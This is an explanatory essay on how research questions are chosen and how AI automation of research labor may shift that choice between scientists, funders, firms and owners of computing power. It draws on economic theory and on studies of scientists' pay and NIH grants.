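# Who Sets the Research Agenda Once AI Does Most Research

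## How research questions are chosen, and what automation changes

A research agenda is the set of questions that receive labor, equipment and money, which can differ a good deal from the questions people say matter. In modern science, it has been shaped by individual researchers following their curiosity, communities of peers, public and philanthropic funders, and firms. All of them depended on trained people to do the work, and those people brought questions of their own. AI systems now do a growing share of research. Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the work, from the literature search to the results, regardless of who chose the question. If it becomes the norm, researchers may lose the influence that came with doing the work. Many more people may also gain the means to pursue questions that nobody would assign researchers to before.

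### Curiosity, peers, funders and firms

Curiosity-driven research is hard to see in a budget because it often happens inside projects approved for other reasons. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that despite pressure from agencies and fashions, thousands of researchers have always pursued angles that no committee endorsed. Jeannot's examples are penicillin, the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe), prions, and the link between the bacterium *H. pylori* and ulcers. These successes don't show how many such pursuits failed, but they do show that some important answers came from questions no planner had asked.

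Few researchers choose entirely alone, though. Their peer community, the other researchers in their field, steers them through review, citation, hiring and prizes. The classic defense of leaving the choice to this community is *The Republic of Science*, by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962). He imagined a team that must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works apart, the team gets nowhere, since few pieces in any one share fit together. If a single director gives all the orders, the team can do no better than the director could alone. The team works fastest when everyone sits around the same puzzle, watches what the others place, and adds any piece that now fits. Polanyi called this the mutual adjustment of independent initiatives and compared it to a market, with published results guiding researchers as prices guide buyers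 and sellers.

In this scheme, a scientist looks for a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard for her. She judges its worth by standards she has learned from the profession: how plausible, accurate and surprising a result is, how much it bears on the rest of science, and how interesting its subject is. Peers enforce those standards when they fill university posts, referee papers and advise on grants. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can also judge neighboring fields, and these overlapping judgments combine into a common opinion.

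Polanyi thought outsiders could not improve on this, and he had seen one attempt fail. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the country's academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, with no visible effect; the one for analytic chemistry never reached Polanyi's department at Manchester. He concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." One failed attempt is weak evidence that shaping science is impossible, and Polanyi expressly set aside the large amount of work in industrial and government laboratories, where researchers had much less freedom to choose. *Does Citizenship Matter in the Republic of Science?* (Antonowicz, Cantwell and colleagues, 2025) finds that the rift he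 described between defenders of academic freedom and advocates of managed research widened in the decades that followed.

American medical research had relied largely on endowments, foundation grants and private gifts, but by the end of the Second World War those sources were shrinking while costs rose. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush (1945) asked the president to replace them with public money. Bush had run the government's wartime research office, which assigned scientists to narrow projects, and he wanted those controls removed in peacetime. He wrote that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects." He proposed that a new agency divide stable, multi-year funding among universities and research institutes, which would keep control of their own policy, staff, methods and scope. The agency would answer to the president and Congress for its program.

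Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 on roughly these lines. Other federal agencies had by then built their own research programs, so it never became the single funder of basic research that Bush had in mind. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) is a deliberate successor to his report. According to the news outlet Eos, it would steer federal money toward AI, bring government science closer to private industry, and take apart and rebuild the process for awarding funds.

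Firms instead weigh the cost of a question against the private value of its answer, which is what the payer can gain from it. The answer's social value is what everyone together gains. Bush trusted industry to turn new knowledge into products, but he expected it to neglect basic research, whose results are too general and unpredictable for any one company to rely on. Here, a neglected question is one whose social value exceeds its cost but which gets little or no work because no payer gains enough. Economists have analyzed this shortfall formally since the late 1950s.

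### Three decisions that people confuse

Arguments about who controls science often treat three separate decisions as one. The first is which area to study, such as cancer or fusion energy. The second is which question to ask within that area, such as whether a certain protein makes a certain tumor resist treatment. The third, made after the results are in, is which of them to pursue further, publish or drop. A control right is the authority to decide which question gets work and when that work stops, and a different party can hold it at each stage.

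Bush's bargain depended on different people making these decisions. Politicians and agencies influenced the areas through their budgets, researchers picked the questions, and peers judged the results. A company can have the right to make all three decisions. Distinguishing areas from questions also exposes a gap in Polanyi's case. His jigsaw argument is about picking the next specific question, where the person closest to the work knows most. The Royal Society's lists concerned whole areas, where outsiders have had more success. In 1968, for example, Congress wrote support for social science into the National Science Foundation's mandate.

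### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The most detailed figures on automated labor come from OpenAI, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. OpenAI judges that it now has an automated "research intern," able to handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need steering; over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

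Automation has moved fastest in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

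OpenAI states that its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is a weak measure of their influence, since a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King, whose earlier robot Adam ran its own experiments on yeast, still rates people above machines at finding questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

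Outside mathematics and software, an idea has to pass a physical test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which this was so and different parties made the three decisions. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for an existing drug that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates from his own expertise, and DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Peltz set the area, Co-Scientist made better specific choices than he did, and only the cell tests could determine which choices were right. Five drugs in one laboratory are a small sample, but this division of labor is typical.

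Generating ideas faster does not speed up this kind of testing. Cell cultures take time to grow. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion. The inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. Clinical trials need volunteers, who are harder to find as treatments target narrower groups of patients. Particle physics needs machines that take years to build. Simulations can screen out bad candidates, but they are often crude approximations, and agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator and fail outside it. Existing records also help, but on their own they mostly reveal correlations, and establishing causes usually requires an intervention. Automated laboratories relax some of these limits where samples and procedures can be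 standardized, but they do little for work that depends on field campaigns or one-off observations.

Even in mathematics, results have to wait for human attention. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, but mathematicians must still read the result, connect it to what they know and decide whether it matters.

### The case that choice passes to owners

The central hypothesis starts from the fact that human researchers supply labor and questions together, so a payer who wants the labor has to accept some of the questions. This gives researchers bargaining power as long as they are hard to replace, and in 1945 they were. Bush called the number of trained scientists the "real ceiling" on new knowledge and estimated that it took at least six years to get from college entry to a doctorate. Researchers this scarce can refuse a dull project, redirect a grant toward a better question,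 or leave.

If AI makes research labor cheap, a funder can put a thousand agents on a question without persuading a single scientist to spend years on it. But the research will still need scarce inputs such as computing power, laboratories, data and trusted checking. Among the most important is research compute, the computing power used for experiments and automated researchers rather than for serving customers. Whoever owns these inputs can decide whether other people's ideas are pursued.

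DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, calls the change a "scarcity inversion" and illustrates it with a hypothetical search for a material that can withstand extreme conditions. Agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to narrow them to forty. The program picks six to make, but only two fit the instruments' schedule. Ideas are plentiful at every stage, and the people who control the budget and the instruments decide which ones are physically tested.

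On this account, owners will favor answers that bring them private value or serve their mission. This harms work on neglected questions most, because many were answered only when a researcher cared enough to fit them into a paid job. The concern extends to safety-relevant questions, whose answers would help prevent serious harm from AI systems. A frontier lab can use its computing power to run an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that looks for ways to make AI models behave as intended, or it can give the same computing power to agents that make its next model more capable.

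An owner of computing power can redirect much of it within a week, while no university could move its chemists into another field that quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the training work the company analyzed, the number of processors assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2 percent. Increased use by other models made up about 85 percent of the loss.

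One could object that picking and checking ideas are also reasoning, so AI should make them easy too. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but answers that some things lie outside computation. No model can reason its way to a measurement that nobody has made, or bear responsibility for an accepted risk. This answer is convincing for materials research and medicine, but the objection still largely holds for mathematics, where the remaining physical input is computing power, which many companies sell.

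The weakest step in the argument is the move from owning something scarce to controlling research questions, since ownership does not by itself give that control. A company that rents processors to anyone does not pick its customers' problems, and an observatory that awards telescope time on the advice of astronomers returns the choice to the peer community. The hypothesis holds only if owners keep the input for themselves or ration it according to their own aims. Jeannot believes that large installations drift that way even when nobody forbids other work, because work outside their purposes becomes slower, less visible and harder to fund. His main example is a single program, the American government's Genesis Mission, which he offers as a warning about a tendency.

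A thousand agents inside one company can see one another's results immediately and adjust to them faster than any human community could. They would have the coordination Polanyi admired without the independence, because a single owner could stop them all.

### The case that more people get to choose

The rival hypothesis is that the same fall in the price of labor will let people pursue questions they previously couldn't afford to study. Suppose a fishing town would pay up to $50,000 to learn why its shellfish are dying. If the analysis would take $200,000 in salaries, the town won't commission it. If agents can do it for $5,000 using public water records, the town gets its answer without having to convince a funder, firm or panel of experts that the question is worth asking. Each fall in the price of labor makes more such questions affordable to someone, including many that are neglected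 today only because research staff cost so much.

OpenAI's Friar says that ideas once held back by time, cost or lack of expertise are becoming practical to pursue. OpenAI sells the service, so its optimism needs some discounting, but others describe the same effect. Google DeepMind, also a seller, notes that scientists with little programming training can now describe the software they need and have a working version in minutes. It suggests that agents could let small teams take on ambitious ideas again after a long drift toward very large teams, and that poorer countries and institutions might gain most if the agents are cheap enough. Even Jeannot, who worries about capture, counts wider access among the benefits because automated research lets non-specialists produce scientific results much as factories made goods affordable to more people.

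Automation could give researchers more freedom to choose their questions, as well as making research cheaper. In Polanyi's republic, a young scientist with an unorthodox idea needs the approval of her seniors to get a post, a grant and assistants. With agents as assistants, she can do much of the work first and seek approval afterward. Her peers would still decide whether to publish or believe the result, but they could no longer stop her from starting. Many people outside the rich institutions also have questions to pursue. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language technology for African languages through open collaboration. Masakhane grew out of human effort, so it is evidence that people want to pursue such questions, but not yet of what happens when they have cheap machine labor.

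How far the rival hypothesis applies depends on which costs the research involves. If answering the fishing town's question requires a research ship for a season, free analysis hardly helps. It may even hurt, because every other town can now make a well-argued case for the same ship. AI labor is not always cheap either. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, or over $150,000 across 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Google DeepMind observes that the cost of a given capability is falling fast, but expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total as they hand over longer and harder tasks. A small laboratory competing with a large one cannot wait for prices to fall, as a town with one question can.

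Both hypotheses could be true. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, anticipates that automation will make it easier to take part at the margins but also increase the advantage of those who already control the models, data and facilities. More people could then ask questions while a shrinking group decides which answers get an expensive test.

The two accounts conflict most over questions that need only computation, such as those in mathematics, software and the analysis of public data. If the rival hypothesis is right, the range of askers and topics should widen first in these fields, whereas if the central one is right, even this work will concentrate on whatever the owners of research compute select. OpenAI's October manuscripts are consistent with both. Mathematicians had already posed the open problems, and OpenAI decided to run a model that no outsider could use on about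 4,000 of them.

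## Economic theory: which questions find a payer

Cheaper research makes more questions affordable, but someone must still pay for the work, either because they gain enough from the answer or because they are free to pay without such a gain. Two American economists developed the standard explanation of why many good questions lack a payer. Richard Nelson set it out in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Kenneth Arrow generalized it in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Both treated an answer as a product and asked what a firm could earn by producing it.

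### Why markets underpay for answers

Suppose three farming questions each cost $40,000 to answer, with $36,000 going to researchers' labor and $4,000 to other inputs, such as computing power and test plots. The figures below are in thousands of dollars, averaged over success and failure.

Suppose three research questions would each cost 40 to answer. Question A is which coating will help one company's seeds sprout. The company would gain 50 from the answer, and society as a whole would gain 60. Question B is which planting date best avoids a common crop disease. Any farmer can copy the answer, so the seed company would gain only 5, although society would gain 100. Question C is how soil bacteria signal to one another. Nobody can sell the answer, so a firm would gain 0, but it would help so many later researchers that society would gain 200. All three answers are worth more to society than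 they cost, but a firm will pay only for A.

Arrow's argument rests on three features of answers. The first is that they are hard to own, as the planting date shows. A farmer can't judge what the date is worth until he hears it, and then he has no reason to pay. If one farmer does pay, he can tell his neighbors. Patents help with the coating because a company can define it and detect copies, but they protect only part of what an answer is worth. Arrow imagined a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, she would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, every inventor who then tested related metals, and everyone who benefited from what those inventors found. No patent office could run such a system. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs.

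Research results are also uncertain. The coating's average private value of 50 might be a one-in-ten chance of 500. A company that could afford only one such project would lose the 40 it spent nine times out of ten, so it might refuse a project that is worthwhile on average. Insurance would remove the risk, but an insured team has less reason to try hard. Arrow thought the best private remedy was a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue. A hundred such projects would cost 4,000 and return about 5,000. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) adds that a firm may hesitate to stake most of its money on one unlikely project even when the knowledge would have tremendous value.

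Finally, answers are useful to people who did not pay for them, and sharing them costs almost nothing. Society gains most if the planting date is free to every farmer, but then no firm can recover its 40. A firm that owns the answer can charge for it, but any price above zero keeps some farmers from using it, so society still loses part of the benefit.

Arrow concluded that firms would invest too little in research generally and least of all in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to other research. Question C is basic research, and a firm could profit from the answer only by keeping it from the other inventors whose work would make it valuable. Arrow wanted governments and other bodies not governed by profit and loss to make up the shortfall. Universities already made up part of it because teaching and research complement each other, which he called "something of a lucky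 accident." In the example, a university pays an academic to teach and leaves her free to choose her research. She happens to find soil bacteria fascinating, and a small grant covers her other costs, so C gets done as well as A, but B does not.

Decades later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his original case but corrected two points. He had assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, but courts and patent offices have since allowed many such patents. One covers an antibody that recognizes stem cells, along with other antibodies that recognize the same target, which in effect gives the holder ownership of a natural substance. Such patents can make a question like C profitable to study, but they also let the holder shut out rival researchers. That worries Nelson because he thinks technology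 advances when many people try competing ideas.

His other correction is that both early papers treated uncertainty as a matter of known odds, whereas in many real cases nobody had imagined the path the research eventually took. No funder has a list that assigns soil bacteria a value of 200. Arrow had seen part of this problem. Early in an investigation there is little basis for preferring one line of research over another, so he favored starting many different studies and dropping the weaker ones as results came in.

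Terence Kealey rejects this conclusion altogether. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews his argument that industry and private philanthropy would support the research society needs, and would do it more efficiently than governments. In the example, Kealey would dispute the zero next to question C. A donor might care enough about soil bacteria to pay 10 for the answer. She would refuse at a cost of 40 but accept at 4, so cheaper research makes his position more plausible. But nothing ensures that donors' interests match social value.

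The overall returns to research are consistent with too little being spent on it. Clancy estimates in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* that a dollar of research and development, public and private together, returns about $5.50 in economic output, or about $11 with other benefits included. These are averages, so they don't show what the next dollar would return or which questions lack a payer.

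### When labor costs almost nothing

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose AI agents can do all the labor in the farming example, initially cost as much as people, and get cheaper at this rate, while other inputs still cost 4. After one year, labor costs 2.8 and the total is 6.8. That is more than B's private value of 5 to the seed company, so B still has no buyer. After two years, labor costs 0.2 and the total is about 4.2, so the seed company will pay for B.

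C still has no buyer. Its private value is zero, so no fall in cost can make it profitable. It gets done only because the academic wants to do it.

The cost of B can also rise again, because agents run on processors that firms with questions like A also need. Those questions would still be profitable at ten times the new cost. If demand from these firms drives up the price of computing power until B costs 6, the seed company drops it. The company would then return to B only with outside support, such as a prize or a purchase commitment of 2.

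| Situation | A: seed coating (private value 50, social value 60) | B: planting date (5, 100) | C: soil bacteria (0, 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labor, total cost 40 | Company pays | Nobody does it | Academic does it |
| Automated labor, total cost 4 | Company pays | Company pays | Academic does it |
| Demand for computing power raises the cost to 6 | Company pays | Nobody does it | Academic does it |
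| The academic post disappears, cost still 6 | Company pays | Nobody does it | Nobody does it |

The last row shows what happens if universities stop paying researchers who are free to choose their own questions. They might stop if they had employed these researchers mainly for labor that agents now supply, or if agents took over the teaching that justified the salary. C then loses its only worker, even though its cost has fallen from 40 to 6. Leaving it undone now gives up a net gain of 194, compared with 160 before.

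C could also get done through a contract instead of a post. Arrow saw no need for firms to be the basic unit of research, and he suggested that governments and charities could contract directly with individuals if those individuals could rent the equipment they needed. Rented processors now make this practical for questions that computation can settle, if a government or charity wants the answer.

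The example assumes that the other inputs are cheap. If B needed 30 in field trials, free labor would not save it.

AI may lower the private value of answering a question as well as the cost. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarizes a conference paper by Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet that models an AI system that passes information on perfectly. People then have less reason to produce original information, because others get it immediately. Suppose the seed company's gain from the planting date came from a season's head start over its rivals. If every farmer's AI assistant knows the date within a day, that gain might fall from 5 to 3, and the company would not pay for the research even if AI had lowered its cost to 4.

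### Freedom as part of a scientist's pay

The academic in the example works on soil bacteria because her employer lets her choose. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) explains why granting this freedom can make economic sense even when a firm could own every result. The paper deliberately leaves out Arrow's ownership problem to focus on the control right. In its model, universities commit to letting scientists choose how to work on an idea, while firms cannot credibly make that promise.

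A product in the model takes several stages of research and is worth *V* if all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative that does nothing for the product. The practical strategy happens to be the one she prefers with probability *α*. Having to follow the strategy she likes less is a burden to her, and *z* is the amount of money that would make up for it. A university pays only her basic wage, *R*, because she always does what she prefers. A firm always orders the practical strategy and must pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. With one stage left, the expected payoffs are:

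- in the firm: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*
- in the university: *αpV* − *R*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the firm does better exactly when *pV* > *z*, when the expected value of success exceeds the burden of taking orders. If *z* is 20 and *p* is one half, a firm should run a stage whose success is worth 100, and a university should run one whose success is worth 30. At earlier stages, *V* is the value of reaching the next stage, which is lower because more can still go wrong. Universities should therefore run the earlier stages and firms the later ones.

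Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that takes ten stages to develop and will be worth $10 billion. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter compared with keeping everyone on the task. At the first stage, the chance of getting through the other nine might be one in a thousand, so completing that stage is worth only about $10 million. It may then make financial sense to hire academics at $100,000 a year instead of industrial scientists at $200,000, even if some of the academics work on other things. In one of their numerical examples, with eight stages and academics who cost nothing, the best plan keeps the first three stages in universities and gives the product a 7.8 percent chance of success. If firms take over after the first stage, they hire fewer scientists and the chance falls to 4.4 percent.

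The argument depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom, and among job offers to young biologists, those with more freedom do pay less. A later paper, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues' *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, predicts that private researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents, a prediction it derives to test against the history of mouse genetics.

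An AI agent requires no extra payment to follow orders, so *z* is zero in the model. The firm then pays the same as the university for labor and can also direct it, so the firm does better than the university whenever success has any value.

The model has another argument for universities, which also fails if academic wages are no lower than industrial ones. When scientists follow their own interests, they sometimes open up new lines of research. Firms in the model ignore these lines, which are so far from a product that they lose money at industrial wages but not at academic ones. Without the wage gap, any new line worth pursuing in a university is also worth pursuing in a firm.

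Cheaper labor also lets firms start research further from a finished product. Suppose a product is worth 1,000 and each stage of research succeeds half the time. A firm can profitably begin up to five stages from the end if each attempt at a stage costs 10, and up to eight if it costs 1. Automation could therefore lead firms to do research that looks quite basic, as long as it leads to something they can sell.

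The remaining argument for universities, which Aghion and colleagues left out, is that academic freedom allows work that nobody would order. C is worth nothing to a firm however many stages it takes, so a firm with obedient agents never assigns them to it. Academic freedom also saved money on wages. If automation removes that saving, a funder interested only in cheap labor will stop offering the freedom.

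Giving orders also takes effort. In an extension of the model, a manager has to study a project before she can tell which strategy is better, and if she doesn't, the scientist chooses. She studies harder when the decision matters more and when the scientist would often choose differently, and less when supervision takes more effort. None of this depends on *z*, so it applies to agents too. An owner of thousands of agents might check the big decisions and leave many small ones to the agents, whose choices would then reflect whatever tendencies they acquired in training. If the owner has trained them to favor what it wants, both its supervision and their freedom matter less.

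### How profits steer invention

The private value of a question, held fixed so far, depends on how many people will pay for the result and how much. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson 1959), a survey of earlier work, described invention as strongly motivated by the prospect of profit, with demand and cost both playing major roles. The economist Daron Acemoglu later developed this idea into the theory of directed technical change, which explains how profits influence the kinds of technology firms invent.

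Suppose firms can invent tools for either of two groups, such as workers with and without a college degree. Goods made by the scarcer group tend to be expensive, so a tool that helps make them earns more per unit. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. But the more abundant group contains more people who can use a tool, which is the market-size effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one group's work can replace the other's, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*.

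In a standard version of the theory, the long-run ratio of the two kinds of technology is proportional to the ratio of the two groups' sizes raised to the power *σ* − 1. If *σ* is 2, doubling the relative number of graduates doubles the relative quality of the tools made for them. If *σ* is one half, the same change lowers that relative quality by about 30 percent, because the price effect is stronger. Acemoglu used the theory to explain why new technology favored skilled workers after the number of college graduates grew.

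Market size can determine whether a company pursues a question. The seed coating's private value of $50,000 could come from a profit of $1 on each of 50,000 bags of seed. If the coating suited only a rare crop that sells 3,000 bags, it would be worth $3,000 to the company, and the company would drop the question even if answering it cost $4,000. The value depends on how many bags people will pay for, so a crop that feeds many poor families may attract less research than one grown for a few rich buyers.

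The same reasoning can apply to computing power. As companies install more processors, the market grows for inventions that make processors more useful. If processors replace human labor easily, this market-size effect should dominate, and research should shift further toward things that processors can do. This would happen without anyone planning it, even if the companies that owned the processors chose none of the research questions.

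These results hold only if inventors can earn something from each user and can move freely between kinds of invention. The theory therefore applies to competition among questions like A. C is outside the market, but it still affects that competition because scientific knowledge influences what an invention costs. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) stresses that open, exploratory research complements and guides the proprietary work of firms. If nobody studies how soil bacteria signal, the seed company may never see many profitable questions about coatings.

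### Will AI make research bolder or more cautious?

Several recent models study how far researchers venture from what they already know. The most hopeful, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), finds conditions under which capable AI brings private choices closer to the social optimum. It builds on a model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider in which every question is a point on a line. Neighboring questions have similar answers, and guesses get less reliable with distance from a known answer. A researcher decides how far past the last known point to search and how hard to try. Her reward is the immediate improvement in other people's decisions. Without AI, she takes steps that are too short and gives up too easily, because she ignores how her discovery would help later researchers.

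Gans then gives the decision-makers an AI tool that perfectly answers any question between two known points, as long as the points are no farther apart than the tool's range. It is useless elsewhere. If doctors know how a drug works at 10 and 50 milligrams, they can use a tool with enough range to learn how it works at 30 milligrams, but not at 100.

The effect is easiest to see when search costs almost nothing. In suitable units, people act on a guess if its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is at most 1. Without AI, a discovery at distance *d* from the last known point is then worth *d* − *d*²/6, for distances up to 3. The best distance is 3, where the discovery is worth 1.5. If an AI tool can fill the gap, the discovery is worth the full *d*. A tool with a range of 1 changes nothing, since a step of 1 is worth only 1. With a range of 2, the researcher shortens her step from 3 to 2, because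 the discovery is then worth 2. With a range of 4, she lengthens her step from 3 to 4. AI with a moderate range can therefore shorten researchers' steps, even though AI with a longer range would lengthen them.

A social planner who also values later research prefers a longer step than individual researchers do, and she keeps to it for a while after they have adjusted to the tool. Once the tool's range is long enough, she too chooses a step equal to the range, and private and social choices of distance agree. Researchers still put too little effort into succeeding, but Gans finds that this shortfall shrinks as the tool improves, provided the benefit to later research grows more slowly than the tool's range. Occasional longer leaps also become more valuable. A leap of 1.8 times the range leaves a gap that the tool cannot cover, but one more discovery in the middle makes the whole gap usable.

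The agreement depends heavily on how Gans pays his researcher. She earns in proportion to the direct value of her answer to everyone who uses it, so she would be well paid for the planting date, which the seed company would not fund at 40. The result describes how far researchers go when someone rewards useful answers, but it doesn't show who would pay them. The model also assumes that human scientists do the research, while AI only fills gaps and helps only the people who use answers. OpenAI's results on long-open mathematical problems suggest that current systems can do more. If AI systems can push the frontier themselves, the tool's range no longer marks the best place for the next discovery.

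Competition can push the other way. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that invent by combining ideas from different fields. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances. Firms may try more distant combinations at low levels of automation but may return to incremental projects at high levels, even though AI makes all combinations easier and distant ones most of all.

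The reason is that AI helps a firm's rivals too. The winner of each round has a monopoly until someone invents a replacement. The monopoly is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate of replacement. With a yearly profit of 10, an interest rate of 5 percent and a replacement rate of 5 percent, it is worth 100. If the replacement rate rises to 45 percent, it is worth 20. Bold inventions lose more value this way because they open up more follow-up work, which attracts more rivals and shortens the inventor's monopoly.

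The result depends on that last assumption. Bazzichi and colleagues show that if bold inventions created no more opportunities for rivals than modest ones, more automation would never make firms more cautious. The model also lets anyone enter the race and gives inventors no royalties from those who build on their work. Greater caution need not slow the growth of knowledge, because smaller advances may come more often. In some simulations, though, growth does slow if firms become cautious fast enough. When each advance adds little enough to knowledge, firms choose less bold inventions than would be best for society.

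If a few companies owned most of the computing power, they could keep rivals out and would have less fear of being replaced. But Arrow showed that even a secure monopolist has a reason to hold back, because an invention replaces profits it already earns. Suppose a product costs 60 to make and customers buy 100 minus P units at a price of P. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 and makes 400. If an invention cuts the cost to 40, it charges 70, sells 30 and makes 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it. If many competing firms sold the product at 60 instead, an outsider who owned the invention could charge them a royalty of 20 on each of the 40 units they sell and earn 800. Society would gain 1,000 if the product sold at its new cost. Arrow accepted that a monopolist may find it easier to keep a discovery to itself, but that advantage has to outweigh the profits the discovery would replace.

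Concentrated ownership might still lead to better choices of research questions. In another paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarize, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could collect and process so much scattered local knowledge that central decisions become more efficient than those of many separate people. This would undermine Polanyi's case against a single director of science, which assumed that no director could know enough. But better information doesn't change who gains from an answer. A profit-seeking owner that knew the soil bacteria were worth 200 to society and the seed coating only 60 would still put its agents on the coating.

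## Studies of scientists and grants: how far money moves questions

Scientists do not work on just any question a payer names. Economists have estimated how much pay scientists give up for some freedom in their research, and how much money it takes to move them to another topic. Most of this evidence comes from the life sciences in the United States, where academic researchers get most of their funding from one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH keeps detailed records of who applied for what.

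### What scientists give up for freedom

The wage saving in Aghion and colleagues' model depends on scientists accepting lower pay for control over their work. Comparing salaries across people is a poor way to check this, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong biologist earns $80,000 in a job that lets her publish, and a weaker one earns $60,000 in a job that doesn't. Freedom then appears to come with higher pay, even if the strong biologist turned down a $100,000 job at a company that wanted her results kept secret.

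*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 1999; final version 2004) avoided the problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. Sixty-six of them had at least two research offers each, 166 in all, from companies, government laboratories, hospitals and universities. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000.

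Across the whole sample, job offers that allowed scientists to publish paid almost the same as those that didn't. But when the same person received both kinds of offer, the ones that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less. A biologist who could earn $60,000 in a job that didn't allow publishing would expect about $45,000 in one that did.

The wage gap probably understates how much scientists value taking part in open science, because a firm whose employees publish may hear of other people's discoveries sooner and may pass some of that gain on in wages. In Stern's model the proportional wage gap is *φβ* − *α*, where *α* is the value the scientist puts on open science, *β* is the firm's gain from it, and *φ* is the share of that gain she receives. His main estimate of the gap is −0.27. If the firm gained 0.2 and gave her half, *α* would be 0.37 rather than 0.27.

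More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. The method also assumes that all the offers were equally serious, and that people with several offers resemble people with one.

Stern's evidence on the freedom to choose research questions points the same way as his evidence on publishing, but it is weaker. Slightly under half of the jobs let the biologist continue her existing projects. These jobs paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for the type of employer. When he asked the biologists to rank their offers by freedom to choose projects, only 16 of 53 put the best-paid job first. With two or three offers each, about 21 (40 percent) would have done so by chance.

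Still, firms could benefit from giving scientists some freedom. Stern calculated that a research-friendly firm that paid 20 percent less could employ nearly 15 percent more scientists of the same ability, assuming salaries made up two-thirds of its research budget.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The NIH funds research through two main channels. In the open channel, scientists propose almost anything they like. In the other, the agency publishes a request for applications on a subject it has chosen and sets aside money for that subject. Officials use these requests to fill gaps where they have no active grants, and members of Congress press for research on particular diseases. But a political priority can become less specific by the time it reaches scientists. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the agency included a Zika vaccine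 in a much broader request for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction. He first measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine built to find related articles. Other things equal, a shared term that is ten times rarer adds ten times as much to the algorithm's similarity score, so two documents that both mention dengue score higher than two that both mention vaccines.

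He then modeled a scientist's chance of applying as depending on closeness, the money available, and how many rivals she should expect. Rivals matter because a large sum attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's odds. Ignoring this effect would make scientists seem to care less about money than they do.

Even with that correction, money had a weak effect. A 1 percent rise in expected funding changed closeness by only about 0.1 percent. A funder would have to offer a scientist four times as much to shift her by one standard deviation. Myers put this at an extra $1 million per year in the version of the abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

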